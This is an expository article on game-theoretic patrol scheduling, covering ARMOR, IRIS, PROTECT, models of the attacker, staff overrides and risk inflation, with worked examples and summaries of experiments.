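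The checkpoint counts suggest that drivers learned where the fixed checkpoints were. At fixed sites, the number of drunk drivers caught per night fell by about 0.1 with each week of checks, compared with an average of 1.3 per night across the trial. At rotating sites, it hardly changed. More frequent checks also reduced the nightly catch at fixed sites but not at rotating ones. Some drivers may have changed when they drove instead of which roads they took. J-PAL reports almost 10% more daytime accidents at stations with rotating sites, although the increase in the 2024 paper is not statistically significant.

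The trial is strong evidence that drivers respond to where the police are, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unpredictability. The rotating stations' checkpoints were harder to predict than those of the fixed stations, but they also covered three roads instead of one. A group that rotated among three roads on a published timetable would have separated the two effects. Only 63% of the assigned checkpoints took place, so the measured effects are probably smaller than they would have been under full enforcement. Drivers learn mostly from their own trips, whereas a terrorist group could study a site for months before acting once.

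### Travel, routine and doubts about the program

Random schedules involve more travel. In the three-target example, the fixed week requires two moves between posts. Daily draws with the same frequencies require 2.9 on average, and the more random plan with a worst loss of 3.5 requires 3.6. The basic objective doesn't include travel time, so someone has to add it if it matters. PROTECT partly accounts for it by limiting the length of each patrol.

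Crews can know their own schedules in advance. Air marshals fly abroad and need to plan far ahead, so Tambe told Lo that the program can draw their schedules early. A marshal may know his flights weeks ahead, and they remain unpredictable to everyone else as long as the list stays secret.

Staff may object more to how detailed a schedule is than to its randomness. ARMOR's first schedules for dog patrols at LAX were very detailed, and the officers preferred a looser version that let them respond to events. But with a looser schedule, officers decide the remaining details themselves, perhaps by habit, so some of the old patterns may return.

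Random schedules can also look broken. An and colleagues report that a Coast Guard user noticed that no patrol in a 60-day test started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m., and asked whether there was a problem with the program. PROTECT gives every starting hour the same probability, so the chance that 60 patrols all miss a given hour is (23/24)<sup>60</sup>, or about 7.8%. On average, a test would therefore leave about 1.9 of the 24 hours (24 × 0.078) without a patrol start, and roughly six in ten tests would leave at least two.

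The question was still sensible, because a programming error could have produced the same gap. More data would settle it. After 200 patrols, the chance that at least one hour is still empty is about 0.5%, so a gap that lasted that long would be a good reason to check the code. Forcing the program to use every hour before repeating one would satisfy the user, but an observer could then work out which hours were left, as with the shuffled week.

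Another user complained that the schedule didn't seem random because the boats kept returning to one area. That area's value was about ten times that of the areas they seldom visited, so the objective required them to return there often. The researchers eventually wrote a briefing on probability and sampling for people without mathematical training. They warn that users will lose confidence in a program if nobody can answer such questions.

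ARMOR's schedules were uneven too. Pita and colleagues compared the same shift in two successive weeks at LAX. One checkpoint's share of the placements rose from 5% to 24%, and another's from zero to 14%. The percentages are consistent with 21 placements a week, and with so few, chance alone could explain changes that large.

### When it helps to be predictable

The defender often gains if the attacker knows the patrol probabilities, as long as today's draw stays secret. In the payoff example at the start, coverage of 75% reduces the attacker's expected gain to 0. If he knows the coverage, he may not attack, and the defender then loses nothing. If he believes that coverage is only 50%, he expects to gain 10 and attacks, and the defender's expected payoff is −1.25 even though actual coverage is still 75%. An agency can therefore benefit from publicizing how much it patrols.

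A guard in a fixed, visible position can also be the right choice, as at target 1 in the four-target example. More generally, Xu and colleagues point out that giving the attacker information can sometimes help the defender when the game is not zero-sum. It never helps the defender in zero-sum games, the only kind on which they tested their method.

Banerjee and colleagues used their data to simulate campaigns that the Rajasthan police had not tried. Each campaign spread 20 checkpoints over up to 120 days. If drivers believed what they did in the trial, the best plan lasted 100 days, put 40% of the checkpoints on the main road and reduced drunk driving by 67%. Announcing the start of the campaign raised the best reduction to 72%. If drivers already knew from long experience how such campaigns worked, the best plan lasted 20 days, put 90% of the checkpoints on the main road and reduced drunk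 driving by 97%.

The 97% is much less certain than the trial's own results. It depends on beliefs the researchers assumed and on their very rough estimate of the cost of meeting a checkpoint. The simulation also kept a tenth of the checkpoints on the two other roads, because drivers who knew those roads were always clear would have used them.

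## Choosing a model of the attacker

The best coverage depends on how the attacker chooses among targets. ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS used a model of a best-responding attacker. People misjudge probabilities and overlook options, so a defender who can predict these mistakes can do better by planning for them. But if the attacker doesn't make them, the defender does worse than if she had planned for a best response.

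Nguyen, Pita and colleagues, in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, describe two competing ways to handle fallible attackers. One is to build a model of human decision-making into the program. The other is to limit the harm attackers can do by departing from their best response, without trying to predict how they will depart from it.

### Quantal response

The best-known model of a fallible attacker is quantal response. He usually picks better targets, and the more a mistake would cost him, the less often he makes it. If *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on are his expected payoffs at the various targets, then:

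*probability that he attacks target i = e^(λUᵢ) / (e^(λU₁) + e^(λU₂) + …)*

Here *e* is about 2.718, and lambda (λ) sets how reliably the attacker chooses the target worth most to him. At λ = 0 he picks at random, and as λ grows toward infinity he approaches a best response. At λ = 1 he is about 2.7 times as likely to attack one target as another worth one point less to him.

The right λ depends on the payoff scale. If an agency scored its targets out of 100 instead of 10, it would have to divide λ by 10 to describe the same attacker.

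In the three-target example, the safe coverage of 5/7, 2/7 and 0 gives the attacker an expected payoff of 2.86 at A, 2.86 at B and 2 at C. If λ is 0.25, he attacks A and B 35.6% of the time each and C 28.8% of the time. The defender's expected loss is 2.61 instead of 2.86, because the attacker sometimes chooses C, where his expected payoff is lower.

The defender can reduce the loss further by moving patrol time from B to A. Each unit of time she moves lowers the expected loss at A by 10 and raises it at B by only 4. The safe plan keeps A's coverage at 5/7, because a best-responding attacker would switch to B if it were any higher. A quantal attacker would move only some of his attacks, so she gains by raising A's coverage to about 0.85.

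| Plan | Coverage of A, B, C | Loss to a quantal attacker (λ = 0.25) | Loss to a best-responding attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.71, 0.29, 0 | 2.61 | 2.86 |
| Partly tuned | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.54 | 3.00 |
| Fully tuned | 0.85, 0.15, 0 | 2.47 | 3.40 |

Compared with the safest plan, the fully tuned plan gains the defender 0.14 if the model is right but loses her an extra 0.54 against a best-responding attacker. That extra loss is the plan's exploitability. If she thinks there is more than about a 21% chance that the attacker is a best responder, and otherwise trusts the model, she should prefer the safest plan to the fully tuned one. The partly tuned plan offers a better trade-off, with about half the gain and a quarter of the exploitability.

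The attacker doesn't have to be perfect for the tuned plan to fail. The next table keeps both plans fixed and changes his λ.

| Attacker's actual λ | Loss, safe plan | Loss, fully tuned plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 2.57 | 2.30 |
| 0.25 | 2.61 | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.95 |
| Infinity (best response) | 2.86 | 3.40 |

If λ is 0.5 instead of 0.25, nearly all of the tuned plan's advantage over the safe plan disappears, and at higher values the tuned plan does worse. The safe plan loses at most 2.86, whatever the attacker does.

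### How PROTECT's designers chose lambda

PROTECT was, as far as its designers knew, the first deployed security system to use quantal response. Shieh and colleagues report that Coast Guard headquarters and the service's mock attacker team prompted them to stop assuming a fully rational attacker. The designers then needed a value for λ, but they had no record of terrorist attacks on the port to estimate it from.

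After discussions with Coast Guard experts, they ruled out both a purely random attacker and a perfect one. An and colleagues explain that specialists in terrorist behavior suggested a broad range of values. With the Boston payoffs, an attacker with a λ of 0.5 chooses almost at random, while one with a λ of 4 concentrates on a single target. The designers took these two values as the ends of the range and chose a value between them as follows:

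1. Assume a value of λ and calculate the best coverage against it.
2. Calculate how well that coverage does on average against attackers whose λ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 4.
3. Repeat for other assumed values and keep the one with the highest average.

A λ of 1.5 performed best. This value is a hedge across the experts' range, and nobody estimated it from terrorists' behavior. It also assumes that every value in the range is equally likely. Because more than half of the range lies above 2, attackers who choose fairly reliably count for more than those who choose erratically. An and colleagues call the choice of λ a complex issue and leave it for future work.

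They then compared PROTECT's coverage with three other plans against simulated attackers with λ from 0 to 6. One plan spread the patrols evenly, another assumed a random attacker, and the last assumed a fully rational one. The first two did well against a random attacker but quickly got worse as λ rose. PROTECT's coverage did better than the plan that assumed a fully rational attacker across the experts' whole range of λ, not only at λ = 1.5.

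The researchers also simulated crews who don't follow the plan exactly, for example because the Coast Guard calls them away to another job. If the plan gave a target a coverage of *p*, the actual coverage could fall anywhere within 0.1 of *p*, or within 0.2 in a harsher test. With this noise, at every λ they tried, PROTECT's coverage did better on average over 200 random samples than the plan that assumes a fully rational attacker.

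The reason is that the fully rational plan leaves several targets tied for the worst expected loss. If coverage varies at random, at least one of them will probably get less coverage than planned, and the attacker can attack it. PROTECT's coverage typically has only one worst target. The three-target example has the same property. The table assumes that each target's coverage varies independently and that a best-responding attacker sees the actual coverage.

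| Largest error in coverage | Loss, safe plan | Loss, fully tuned plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 3.40 |
| 0.1 | 3.12 | 3.40 |
| 0.2 | 3.38 | 3.41 |

With errors of up to 0.2, the safe plan loses almost all its advantage, even against the attacker it was designed for. An agency whose crews often miss patrols therefore has less reason to choose it.

Errors in the attacker's observations helped PROTECT in the simulations. When only one target is worst for the defender, an attacker who misjudges the coverage may choose a less harmful one. Under the plan that assumes a fully rational attacker, several targets are tied for worst, so he mostly ends up at another of them and his errors make little difference.

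All these tests shared PROTECT's assumptions that attackers follow the quantal formula and value the targets as the Boston data specified. The results are good evidence that 1.5 is a tolerable choice if the true λ is somewhat different, but they can't show whether terrorists choose targets this way. The tests also covered values of λ only up to 6. Without noise, the fully rational plan can't do worse than PROTECT's against a perfect best responder, because it minimizes the loss against such an attacker.

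### Attackers who haven't watched for long

Quantal response assumes that the attacker knows the coverage but chooses imperfectly. He may also be wrong about the coverage. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) presents COBRA, an algorithm that allows for both kinds of error.

COBRA allows for imperfect choices by assuming that the attacker may pick any target whose payoff is within a set tolerance of his best. The defender then prepares for an attack on whichever of those targets would hurt her most. In a zero-sum game the tolerance changes nothing, because an attack that gives the attacker a lower payoff also does the defender less harm.

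To allow for poor information, COBRA uses a finding from psychology called anchoring. People who know nothing about a set of events tend to treat them as equally likely, and they give up this assumption slowly as evidence comes in. COBRA models the attacker's belief as a mixture:

*believed probability = α × equal probability + (1 − α) × true probability*

An agency sets α near 1 if it expects the attacker to see little of its patrols and near 0 if it expects him to watch often and carefully.

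In the three-target example, planning for an ignorant attacker can make the defender's expected loss very small, but it risks a large loss if the attacker has watched for longer than the defender assumed. Suppose α is 0.5 and the patrol is at A on 99% of days and at B on the rest. The attacker believes that A's coverage is 66%, so he expects to gain 3.38 there and 3.31 at B. He attacks A, and the defender's expected loss is 0.10. If he has watched long enough to know the true coverage, he attacks B instead, and the expected loss is 3.96.

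Pita and colleagues tested COBRA on 218 people, who played 2,960 games in total. In each game, three pirates guarded eight doors, one for each terminal at LAX, and the player tried to steal treasure from behind one of the doors. Rewards ran from 1 to 10 and penalties from −10 to −1, a scale like the one used at the airport. The researchers compared six ways of placing the pirates, under four sets of payoffs and four conditions for how much the players could observe.

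The version of COBRA that combined tolerance with anchoring gave the defender significantly higher rewards than the existing methods. The algorithm then in use at LAX sometimes did worse than simple baselines such as choosing the doors at random. Allowing for anchoring seemed to help in all four observation conditions. This suggests that people don't fully use the probabilities they are given, though it is weaker evidence about an attacker who has spent a year studying one airport.

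### Limiting the loss without a prediction

COBRA's tolerance has a sharp edge. It protects the defender if the attacker gives up slightly less than the tolerance, but not if he gives up slightly more. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaced the edge with a sliding limit in an algorithm called MATCH. If the attacker departs from his best target, the defender's extra loss may be no more than β times what he gives up by doing so:

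*defender's extra loss ≤ β × attacker's sacrifice*

With β = 1, if the attacker makes a mistake that loses him 2 points, the defender loses at most 2 points more than she planned for. A very large β removes this protection, and β = 0 gives the same guarantee as planning for the worst the attacker could do.

The warship example illustrates these limits. The agency would lose 10 at the fuel terminal or 4 at the ship, while the attacker values the terminal at 3 and the ship at 10. The first plan in the table leaves him indifferent between the two targets, and he should prefer the ship under the other three.

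| Plan | Coverage of terminal | Loss if he attacks the ship | Loss if he attacks the terminal | His sacrifice if he picks the terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, tie in her favor | 0.23 | 0.92 | 7.69 | 0 |
| COBRA, tolerance of 1 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 6.92 | 1.00 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.48 | 1.93 | 5.19 | 3.26 |
| Zero-sum plan | 0.71 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 6.29 |

MATCH roughly doubles the expected loss from the attack the agency expects, but the attacker would have to make a much larger mistake to pick the terminal, and that choice would do less damage. The agency doesn't have to estimate how often he makes mistakes, although it still has to choose β and rely on its estimates of his payoffs.

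Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with a quantal response algorithm in a similar game, in which three guards protected eight gates. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Players received $1.50, plus or minus 15 cents for each point they won or lost in a sample of their games, but never owed money. They saw both sides' payoffs for every gate and the exact probability that it was guarded. The researchers added two games with an obvious best choice and discarded the results of anyone who missed it.

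The 363 participants played 8,823 games with 104 sets of payoffs. Four sets came from earlier research. The researchers picked the other 100 from 1,000 random sets to include cases where the two algorithms gave similar coverage and cases where their coverage differed widely. They set β to 1 throughout and λ to 0.75, close to an earlier estimate.

MATCH did significantly better in 42 of the 100 new games, the quantal plan did significantly better in 6, and neither had a significant lead in the other 52. Pita and colleagues count those 52 as games where MATCH did "at least as well", but each group had only 25 to 42 players, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

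They also tested whether the quantal formula predicted the players' choices. The test rejected it in 83 games.

| | MATCH better | No significant difference | Quantal plan better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula rejected (83 games) | 40 | 40 | 3 |
| Formula not rejected (17 games) | 2 | 12 | 3 |

Pita and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that even a decent model of human choice may not be enough. The table also supports a milder reading, that the quantal plan was competitive where the formula fitted the players' choices and lost heavily where it didn't. This is the same trade-off as in the three-target example, but with real players.

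A badly chosen λ might have explained the quantal plan's losses, so the researchers estimated a new one for each of 15 games and recruited 41 more players. The estimates ranged from 0.01, which is almost random choice, to 1.39. MATCH still won significantly in 8 games, with no clear winner in the other 7, and the test rejected the formula in all 15. However, the researchers had picked these games from the 42 that MATCH had already won, which put the quantal plan at a disadvantage. The spread of estimates is more useful to an agency, because it suggests that λ can't safely be carried over from one set of payoffs to another, even when the players come from the same pool.

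### Weights on what the attacker notices

Another explanation for the poor fit is that people don't calculate expected payoffs. They may look at how well guarded a gate is and how much it pays, then weigh the two roughly. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded to MATCH with a model of this kind. It is known as SUQR, for subjective utility quantal response, and it keeps the quantal formula but replaces each expected payoff with a weighted sum:

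*appeal of a target = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × attacker's reward + w₃ × attacker's penalty*

Researchers estimate the weights from people's choices. The weight on coverage is normally negative, since guards put people off.

The choice of formula can matter a great deal. Suppose the attacker weights coverage at −8 and reward at 0.4 (both numbers are invented). The penalties in the three-target example are all 0. Under the safe coverage, A's appeal is −8 × 0.714 + 0.4 × 10, or about −1.71, B's is −0.69 and C's is 0.8. This attacker chooses C about 76% of the time because it is unguarded and he strongly dislikes guards. The quantal attacker with a λ of 0.25 chooses it 29% of the time.

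Planning with these weights did better than MATCH in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, reversing the earlier result. A model can therefore beat a robust method if it describes the people it models well enough. But SUQR has more parameters to estimate than quantal response, so it needs more data on the attacker's choices.

Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, note that researchers don't agree on which model best reflects human biases, and that defenders usually know little about their adversaries. One model they consider is prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. They weight losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, a standard value.

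That figure alone could change a schedule a lot. At the target described at the start, coverage of 75% reduces the attacker's expected gain to 0. If his loss of 10 when caught feels like 22.5 to him, coverage of 57% is enough. But at 57%, an attacker without this bias expects to gain about 7, so he attacks.

Żychowski and Mańdziuk propose training a neural network on past attacks instead of choosing a model. In their tests, the network learned from 5,000 examples for each game, all simulated with one of the standard models. No port or airport has nearly that many attacks to learn from.

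### Who played the attacker

Nobody has tested these models on terrorists. The MATCH players were online workers who risked a few dollars at most. They saw every probability and payoff, made their choices alone and learned the result after each game. Nguyen and colleagues also tested security intelligence experts, whose choices were closer to a best response than the Mechanical Turk workers' were. Planning with SUQR still did better against the experts than assuming perfect rationality, but its lead over MATCH was smaller than it had been against the workers.

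It is hard to say whether terrorists would have a higher or lower λ than online workers. A group that plans one attack for months can compare its options far more carefully than someone earning a small bonus, which suggests a higher λ. But the group has to infer the coverage from what it sees at the site, and its members may disagree about what they want. An agency that doesn't know the group's payoffs will also find its choices harder to predict, so a low λ can represent the agency's ignorance as well as the attacker's mistakes.

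Smugglers and fare evaders are a little more like the players in that they try repeatedly and find out each time whether they were caught. They can learn from their mistakes, so a plan that exploits those mistakes may work less well after a few months. Their repeated attempts also leave records, as poachers' snares do, and an agency can use these records to estimate a model of the attacker. However, attackers who know this may act as if they had different preferences.

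The experiments therefore give only weak support for accepting a highly exploitable plan when the attack is rare and very damaging. They better support checking how a plan performs when the attacker makes small mistakes, because nearly everyone who has played these games has made them.

### When the attacker is indifferent

Even a perfectly rational attacker can upset a plan if two targets are worth the same to him. In game theory, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that he breaks the tie in the defender's favor, while the more pessimistic weak Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that he picks the target that is worst for the defender.

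The usual defense of the optimistic version is that the defender can break the tie by shifting her strategy slightly. In the small abstract game at the start, the leader's coin toss earns her 2.5 if the follower picks *d*, but only 0.5 if he picks *c*. If she instead plays *b* 51% of the time, *d* becomes slightly better for him, and her payoff falls by only 0.01.

That works if he notices an advantage of 0.02. A quantal follower with a λ of 4 would still choose *c* 48% of the time, and the leader would get about 1.53. If she plays *b* 85% of the time, she gets about 2.04 from the same follower, although she would get only 2.15 instead of 2.5 from one who best-responds. The leader should therefore move well away from the tie, as MATCH does in the warship example.

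The 2026 theorem by Bulinski and colleagues explains why such ties are so common in general games where one player commits first. Each reply the follower could make is best against some region of the leader's mixed strategies. The leader's payoff is linear within each region, so it is highest at a corner. For almost all payoffs, if the best corner involves randomizing, it also touches the region of another reply. The follower is then indifferent between the two replies, but they would be equally good for the leader only by coincidence.

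If both players' payoffs can vary freely and the leader's best strategy involves no randomizing, the problem almost never arises. It can't arise in a zero-sum game, because two replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

Bulinski and colleagues also studied the gap, which is how much the leader loses if the follower breaks the tie against her. If the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from −*W* to *W*, the chance of an unstable strategy with a gap of at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/*W*. Negligible gaps are therefore rare when payoffs vary widely, although the theorem doesn't imply that most gaps are large. In the warship example, where the attacker is indifferent under the first plan, the gap is 7.69 − 0.92 = 6.77.

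The theorem may not strictly apply to security games, so an agency should check its own game by recalculating the expected loss with every tie broken against it. This check is especially worthwhile when patrols have to follow fixed tours, because there may be no small shift in coverage that breaks the tie in the agency's favor.

### When the attacker can't see the coverage

An attacker may also choose a target without watching the patrols first. The standard prediction is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. The defender rarely knows whether an attacker has been watching, so it would be a problem if she needed a different plan for each case.

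The LAX result described at the start, that one plan works against both kinds of attacker, follows from a more general proof by Korzhyk and colleagues. In a security game where the attacker strikes once, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly her minimax strategies, which minimize the attacker's best expected payoff. The defender's Stackelberg strategy is also one of these if every patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group. This condition holds at LAX, where each patrol covers one target, and Korzhyk and colleagues say it also holds for port patrols.

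The proof relies on the defender being able to adjust coverage at each target separately. Suppose a plan left the attacker's best payoff higher than necessary. She could then add coverage at all his favorite targets while keeping them his favorites. He would still attack one of those targets, which would now be better protected, so the first plan can't have been her best.

The result applies to coverage, but the defender's expected loss can still depend on whether the attacker watches. In the warship example, 0.23 is the right coverage of the terminal in both cases. If he watches and breaks the tie in her favor, she loses 0.92. In the Nash equilibrium, he attacks the terminal two-sevenths of the time, and she loses 2.86 on average, the same as under the zero-sum plan.

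A minimax strategy in this sense minimizes the attacker's payoff rather than the defender's worst loss, so it is also not always the safest plan for her. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one patrol and three targets that appeal equally to the attacker. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for stopping an attack, depending on the target, and 0 otherwise. The minimax strategy covers each target a third of the time, and her expected payoff could be as low as 1/3. Covering the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 guarantees her an expected payoff of 6/11. The two plans are the same in zero-sum games, so they would not have differed in Boston if PROTECT had assumed a best-responding attacker.

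Air marshals don't meet the condition on patrols because they have to fly whole tours. In another of the paper's examples, there is one marshal and two tours, the first made up of flights 1 and 2 and the second of flights 3 and 4. The attacker never wants to attack flight 3 or 4, and the defender would much rather he chose flight 1 than flight 2. If he watches, she should guard the first tour only half the time, which keeps flight 1 attractive enough for him to choose it, and her payoff is 9.5. If he doesn't watch, she has no reason to send the marshal on the second tour, so the marshal always flies the first. The attacker expects this and picks flight 2, and her payoff is −2. Such cases seem to be unusual, since in simulated games that didn't meet the condition, the Stackelberg strategy was almost always a Nash strategy too.

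The match fails much more often when the attacker can strike several targets at once. In the paper's example, the defender has one patrol and the attacker can strike two of three targets. The target most attractive to him is so sensitive that the defender loses 11 if it is attacked without a patrol and 10 even with one, so a patrol there is useful mainly as a deterrent. If he watches her patrols before attacking, she should guard that target two-thirds of the time, which is just enough to make him attack the other two instead. If he doesn't watch, he will attack it anyway, and she should split the patrol between the other two, where it reduces the loss from an attack by 3 rather than 1.

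## How staff and agencies bend the schedule

Planned coverage protects a target only if patrols carry it out. After the program proposes a schedule, an officer can change the timetable, a scheduler can move people between assignments, and a senior official can send them to do something else. Managers can also influence the schedule before the program runs by overstating the value of their sites. Many changes to the proposed schedule are sensible because people know things that nobody has entered into the program. But changes made for good and bad reasons can look the same on a timetable, so an agency needs other records to tell them apart.

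### Overrides at LAX

Pita and colleagues gave ARMOR's users three ways to override the checkpoint schedule. A "forced checkpoint" puts officers on a particular road at a particular time, and a "forbidden checkpoint" keeps them off it. With "at least one checkpoint", the user marks several time slots, and the program schedules a checkpoint in one or more of them. The designers expected officers to use these options sparingly, for instance when they had specific intelligence about one road.

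One example has three roads, A, B and C, and two checkpoints. A and B are valuable and C is not, so the program chooses A and B with probability 70%, A and C with 15%, and B and C with 15%. If a user forbids checkpoints on C, the program always chooses A and B. The chance of a checkpoint then rises from 85% to 100% on both A and B, and falls from 30% to zero on C.

The paper gives no payoffs for this case, but values of 14 for A and B and 3 for C would produce exactly this mix in a zero-sum game. The expected loss is then 2.1 on every road (14 × 0.15 at A and B, 3 × 0.7 at C). The table shows how the worst loss grows if officers keep making the same override. These figures hold if the attacker has learned how often each road has a checkpoint but can't tell on which days officers have stepped in, and if forcing a checkpoint removes every combination that doesn't include it.

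| Override | Coverage of A, B, C that day | Worst loss, one day in ten | Worst loss, every other day | Worst loss, every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85%, 85%, 30% | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Forbid C | 100%, 100%, 0% | 2.19 | 2.55 | 3.00 |
| Force C | 50%, 50%, 100% | 2.59 | 4.55 | 7.00 |
| Forbid A | 0%, 100%, 100% | 3.29 | 8.05 | 14.00 |

Keeping officers away from A one day in ten does more damage than keeping them away from C every day.

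Pita and colleagues warn that frequent constraints can completely change the mixed strategy and void the guarantee that it is optimal. The guarantee applies to the probabilities the program calculated, but an attacker who watches the roads learns the actual patrol frequencies, which move further from those probabilities each time someone intervenes.

A single override that the attacker can't foresee does little harm. If the police have good intelligence about C, they should put a checkpoint there. Habitual overrides are more dangerous. If officers forbid a checkpoint at A whenever traffic is heavy, an attacker who notices can wait for a busy morning and inflict a loss of 14, however rare such mornings are.

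The "at least one" option has a milder version of this problem. Suppose a supervisor wants C to have a checkpoint at least once in five days. Random draws would leave it without one in only about 17% of weeks, so the rule seldom changes anything. But in 24% of weeks, C will have had no checkpoint after four days. If the program meets the rule by adding one on the last day when necessary, anyone who knows this can be sure in those weeks that C will have a checkpoint on the fifth day.

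ARMOR displays an alert if a user forces a combination that had a zero or very low probability, or forbids a very likely one, but it never removes a constraint itself. Forbidding C in the example rules out two combinations with a probability of 15% each, which may not be enough to trigger an alert. Pita and colleagues don't describe an alert for a user who makes the same small change every day, and they leave the subtler effects of constraints to future work.

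At the end of 2009, Pita and colleagues reported that the police rarely used ARMOR's overrides. They gave no count, so "rarely" is only the designers' impression. They still considered the option important because it built confidence in the system and helped the organization accept it. In their view, security forces are unlikely to adopt a program for everyday use if it doesn't let them adapt to events.

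A count of overrides would also miss some of the officers' discretion. The dog handlers disliked the detailed early schedules, and they could decide much of the looser version themselves without overriding anything.

An override log would record every change, who made it and why. Without a log, an auditor has to compare planned coverage with actual coverage, which takes much longer. If officers forbid a checkpoint at A one day in ten, its coverage falls from 85% to 76.5%. Over 30 days, A would have about 23 checkpoints instead of 25 or 26, which could easily be chance. Over 100 days, it would have about 77 instead of 85, a gap that chance seldom produces. With a log, the auditor could see the pattern and the officers' reasons within a few weeks. ARMOR could save finished schedules, so the slower comparison was possible, but Pita and colleagues describe neither a log nor such a comparison.

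### Flights moved for private reasons

The most serious public allegation that someone changed a patrol schedule for personal reasons concerns the air marshals. Sillers (2015), in *Investigation finds federal employee rearranged flights for air marshal trysts*, summarized a story by the investigative outlet Reveal. The story alleged that an employee who dealt with delayed and missed flights had searched personnel files and flight schedules for marshals she wanted to date, then rearranged flights to meet them or to do favors for others. More than 60 government employees were reportedly under investigation, and officials were trying to find out whether high-risk flights had gone without marshals. The TSA, which runs the service, neither confirmed nor denied an investigation. A month later, Reveal's *Dereliction of Duty* (2015) described the employees as "suspected" and reported that the internal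 inquiry had become a criminal one.

Congress held a hearing on the matter in September 2015 (House Oversight Committee, 2016). The chairman, Jason Chaffetz, stated as fact that marshals had left their assigned flights in 2012 for sexual encounters. The senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, attributed the story to press reports. Heather Book, who ran the TSA's disciplinary office, confirmed that the case was still under investigation and reported no charges.

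These sources show that there was an investigation, but not how many flights anyone changed or whether a high-risk flight lost its marshals. A later audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, *The Federal Air Marshal Service Has Sufficient Policies and Procedures* (2017), made no recommendations. But Congress had asked for a review of the service's rules on misconduct, not of whether the allegations were true.

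None of these sources mentions IRIS. Chaffetz spoke of flights "across the United States", whereas IRIS scheduled international ones, but that is weak evidence against a link. The chairman kept all discussion of how the service selects flights out of the open hearing. In any case, the employee reportedly handled flights after marshals had been assigned to them, so she could have altered a schedule whether or not a program had produced it.

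In the earlier example of four flights, one marshal flies the C/D tour nine days in fourteen, and the worst expected loss is 3.21. If someone moves him to the A/B tour on one in ten of his C/D days, the worst expected loss rises to 3.79. However, if two marshals swap trips and both flights still have a marshal, coverage doesn't change. An agency can therefore let staff trade trips for personal reasons, as long as they don't leave a flight without its marshal.

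Marshals have good reasons to want such trades. In 2024 testimony published in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Future of FAMS* (2025), John Casaretti, president of the Air Marshal Association, described shifts of more than 20 hours and constantly changing schedules. He said a marshal may learn at the end of a shift that he has another eight or nine hours to fly and, unlike airline crews, can't give up a trip when he is tired. One obstacle on international trips is that the destination country has already cleared a particular person to enter. A written statement in the same record cites a 2012 Harvard study that reportedly found 75% of marshals were short of sleep on domestic missions and 84% on international ones.

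The basic model counts a flight as covered whether the marshal is alert or exhausted, so its objective overstates protection when marshals are tired. If tired marshals stopped only 80% of the attacks that rested ones would, their 50% coverage would protect flights only as well as 40% coverage by rested ones. The 80% is an invented figure, and the hearing produced no measurement of how much fatigue reduces protection.

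Honest changes also make dishonest ones harder to find. According to GAO, the schedule changes needed to make room for short-notice missions more than doubled after the service took on more of these missions in March 2018. The service reports that it later reduced the number by staffing them differently. Flagging every changed flight would give auditors far too many to examine. They would learn more by checking each change against airline delays, sick leave and mission requests, then looking for employees whose changes often lack such an explanation or repeatedly benefit the same people. Requiring a second person to approve changes would make private arrangements harder to hide.

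The service's own figures were poorly suited to finding gaps. Tina Won Sherman of GAO told the 2024 hearing that in 2016 the service reported its performance as a single score combining 11 categories. A category 20% above its target can cancel out one 20% below, so the total may look fine even when some high-risk flights get too little coverage. In 2017, the service began reporting all 11 results to its leaders. GAO also found in 2020 that the service did not compare marshals' actual shifts and rest periods with its guidelines, which normally limited domestic shifts to 10 hours. By August 2024, the service had designed a report that made the comparison but was not yet producing it regularly or giving it to its leaders.

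### Overstating the risk

A local manager who can't change the schedule may still be able to change the risk estimates it is based on. If money or patrols go to the sites with the highest stated risk, every manager has a reason to overstate the risk at their own site. The overstatement may be sincere, since someone responsible for a ferry terminal thinks about attacks on ferry terminals all day and may rate the danger higher than an outsider would.

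The best-known American example is the National Asset Database, a list of possible targets that the Department of Homeland Security compiled largely from state submissions. In 2006, the department's inspector general reported that it contained about 77,000 sites, including a petting zoo, a popcorn factory and a flea market. Indiana had the most entries of any state, about 50 percent more than New York and more than twice as many as California.

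The states had an incentive to send long lists because the federal government awarded security grants partly on the basis of risk. But the odd entries don't prove that any state inflated its list to get money, because the states had received little guidance on what to include and had interpreted the request differently. The department also defended the database as an inventory rather than a ranking of critical sites. The database is evidence of how target lists grow when many offices contribute to them, but no security game used it to schedule patrols, so it doesn't show how much inflated values have distorted a real schedule.

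To see how the incentive would work, suppose each site in the three-target example has its own manager, who rates the site on a scale with a maximum of 10. The honest ratings are 10 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, and there is one patrol. The table gives the true expected losses after the managers of B and C raise their ratings to 10.

| Who overstates | Coverage of A, B, C | Loss at A | Loss at B | Loss at C |
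|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5/7, 2/7, 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2 |
| B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

B and C are both better protected than they were under honest ratings, and only A, whose rating can't go above 10, loses protection. The attacker will strike A in either case, so B and C never suffer an attack that might make their managers reconsider. If only B's manager had exaggerated and the scale had no upper limit, A's manager could restore the original schedule by raising his rating to 25. The two ratings could then keep rising together without changing anyone's coverage.

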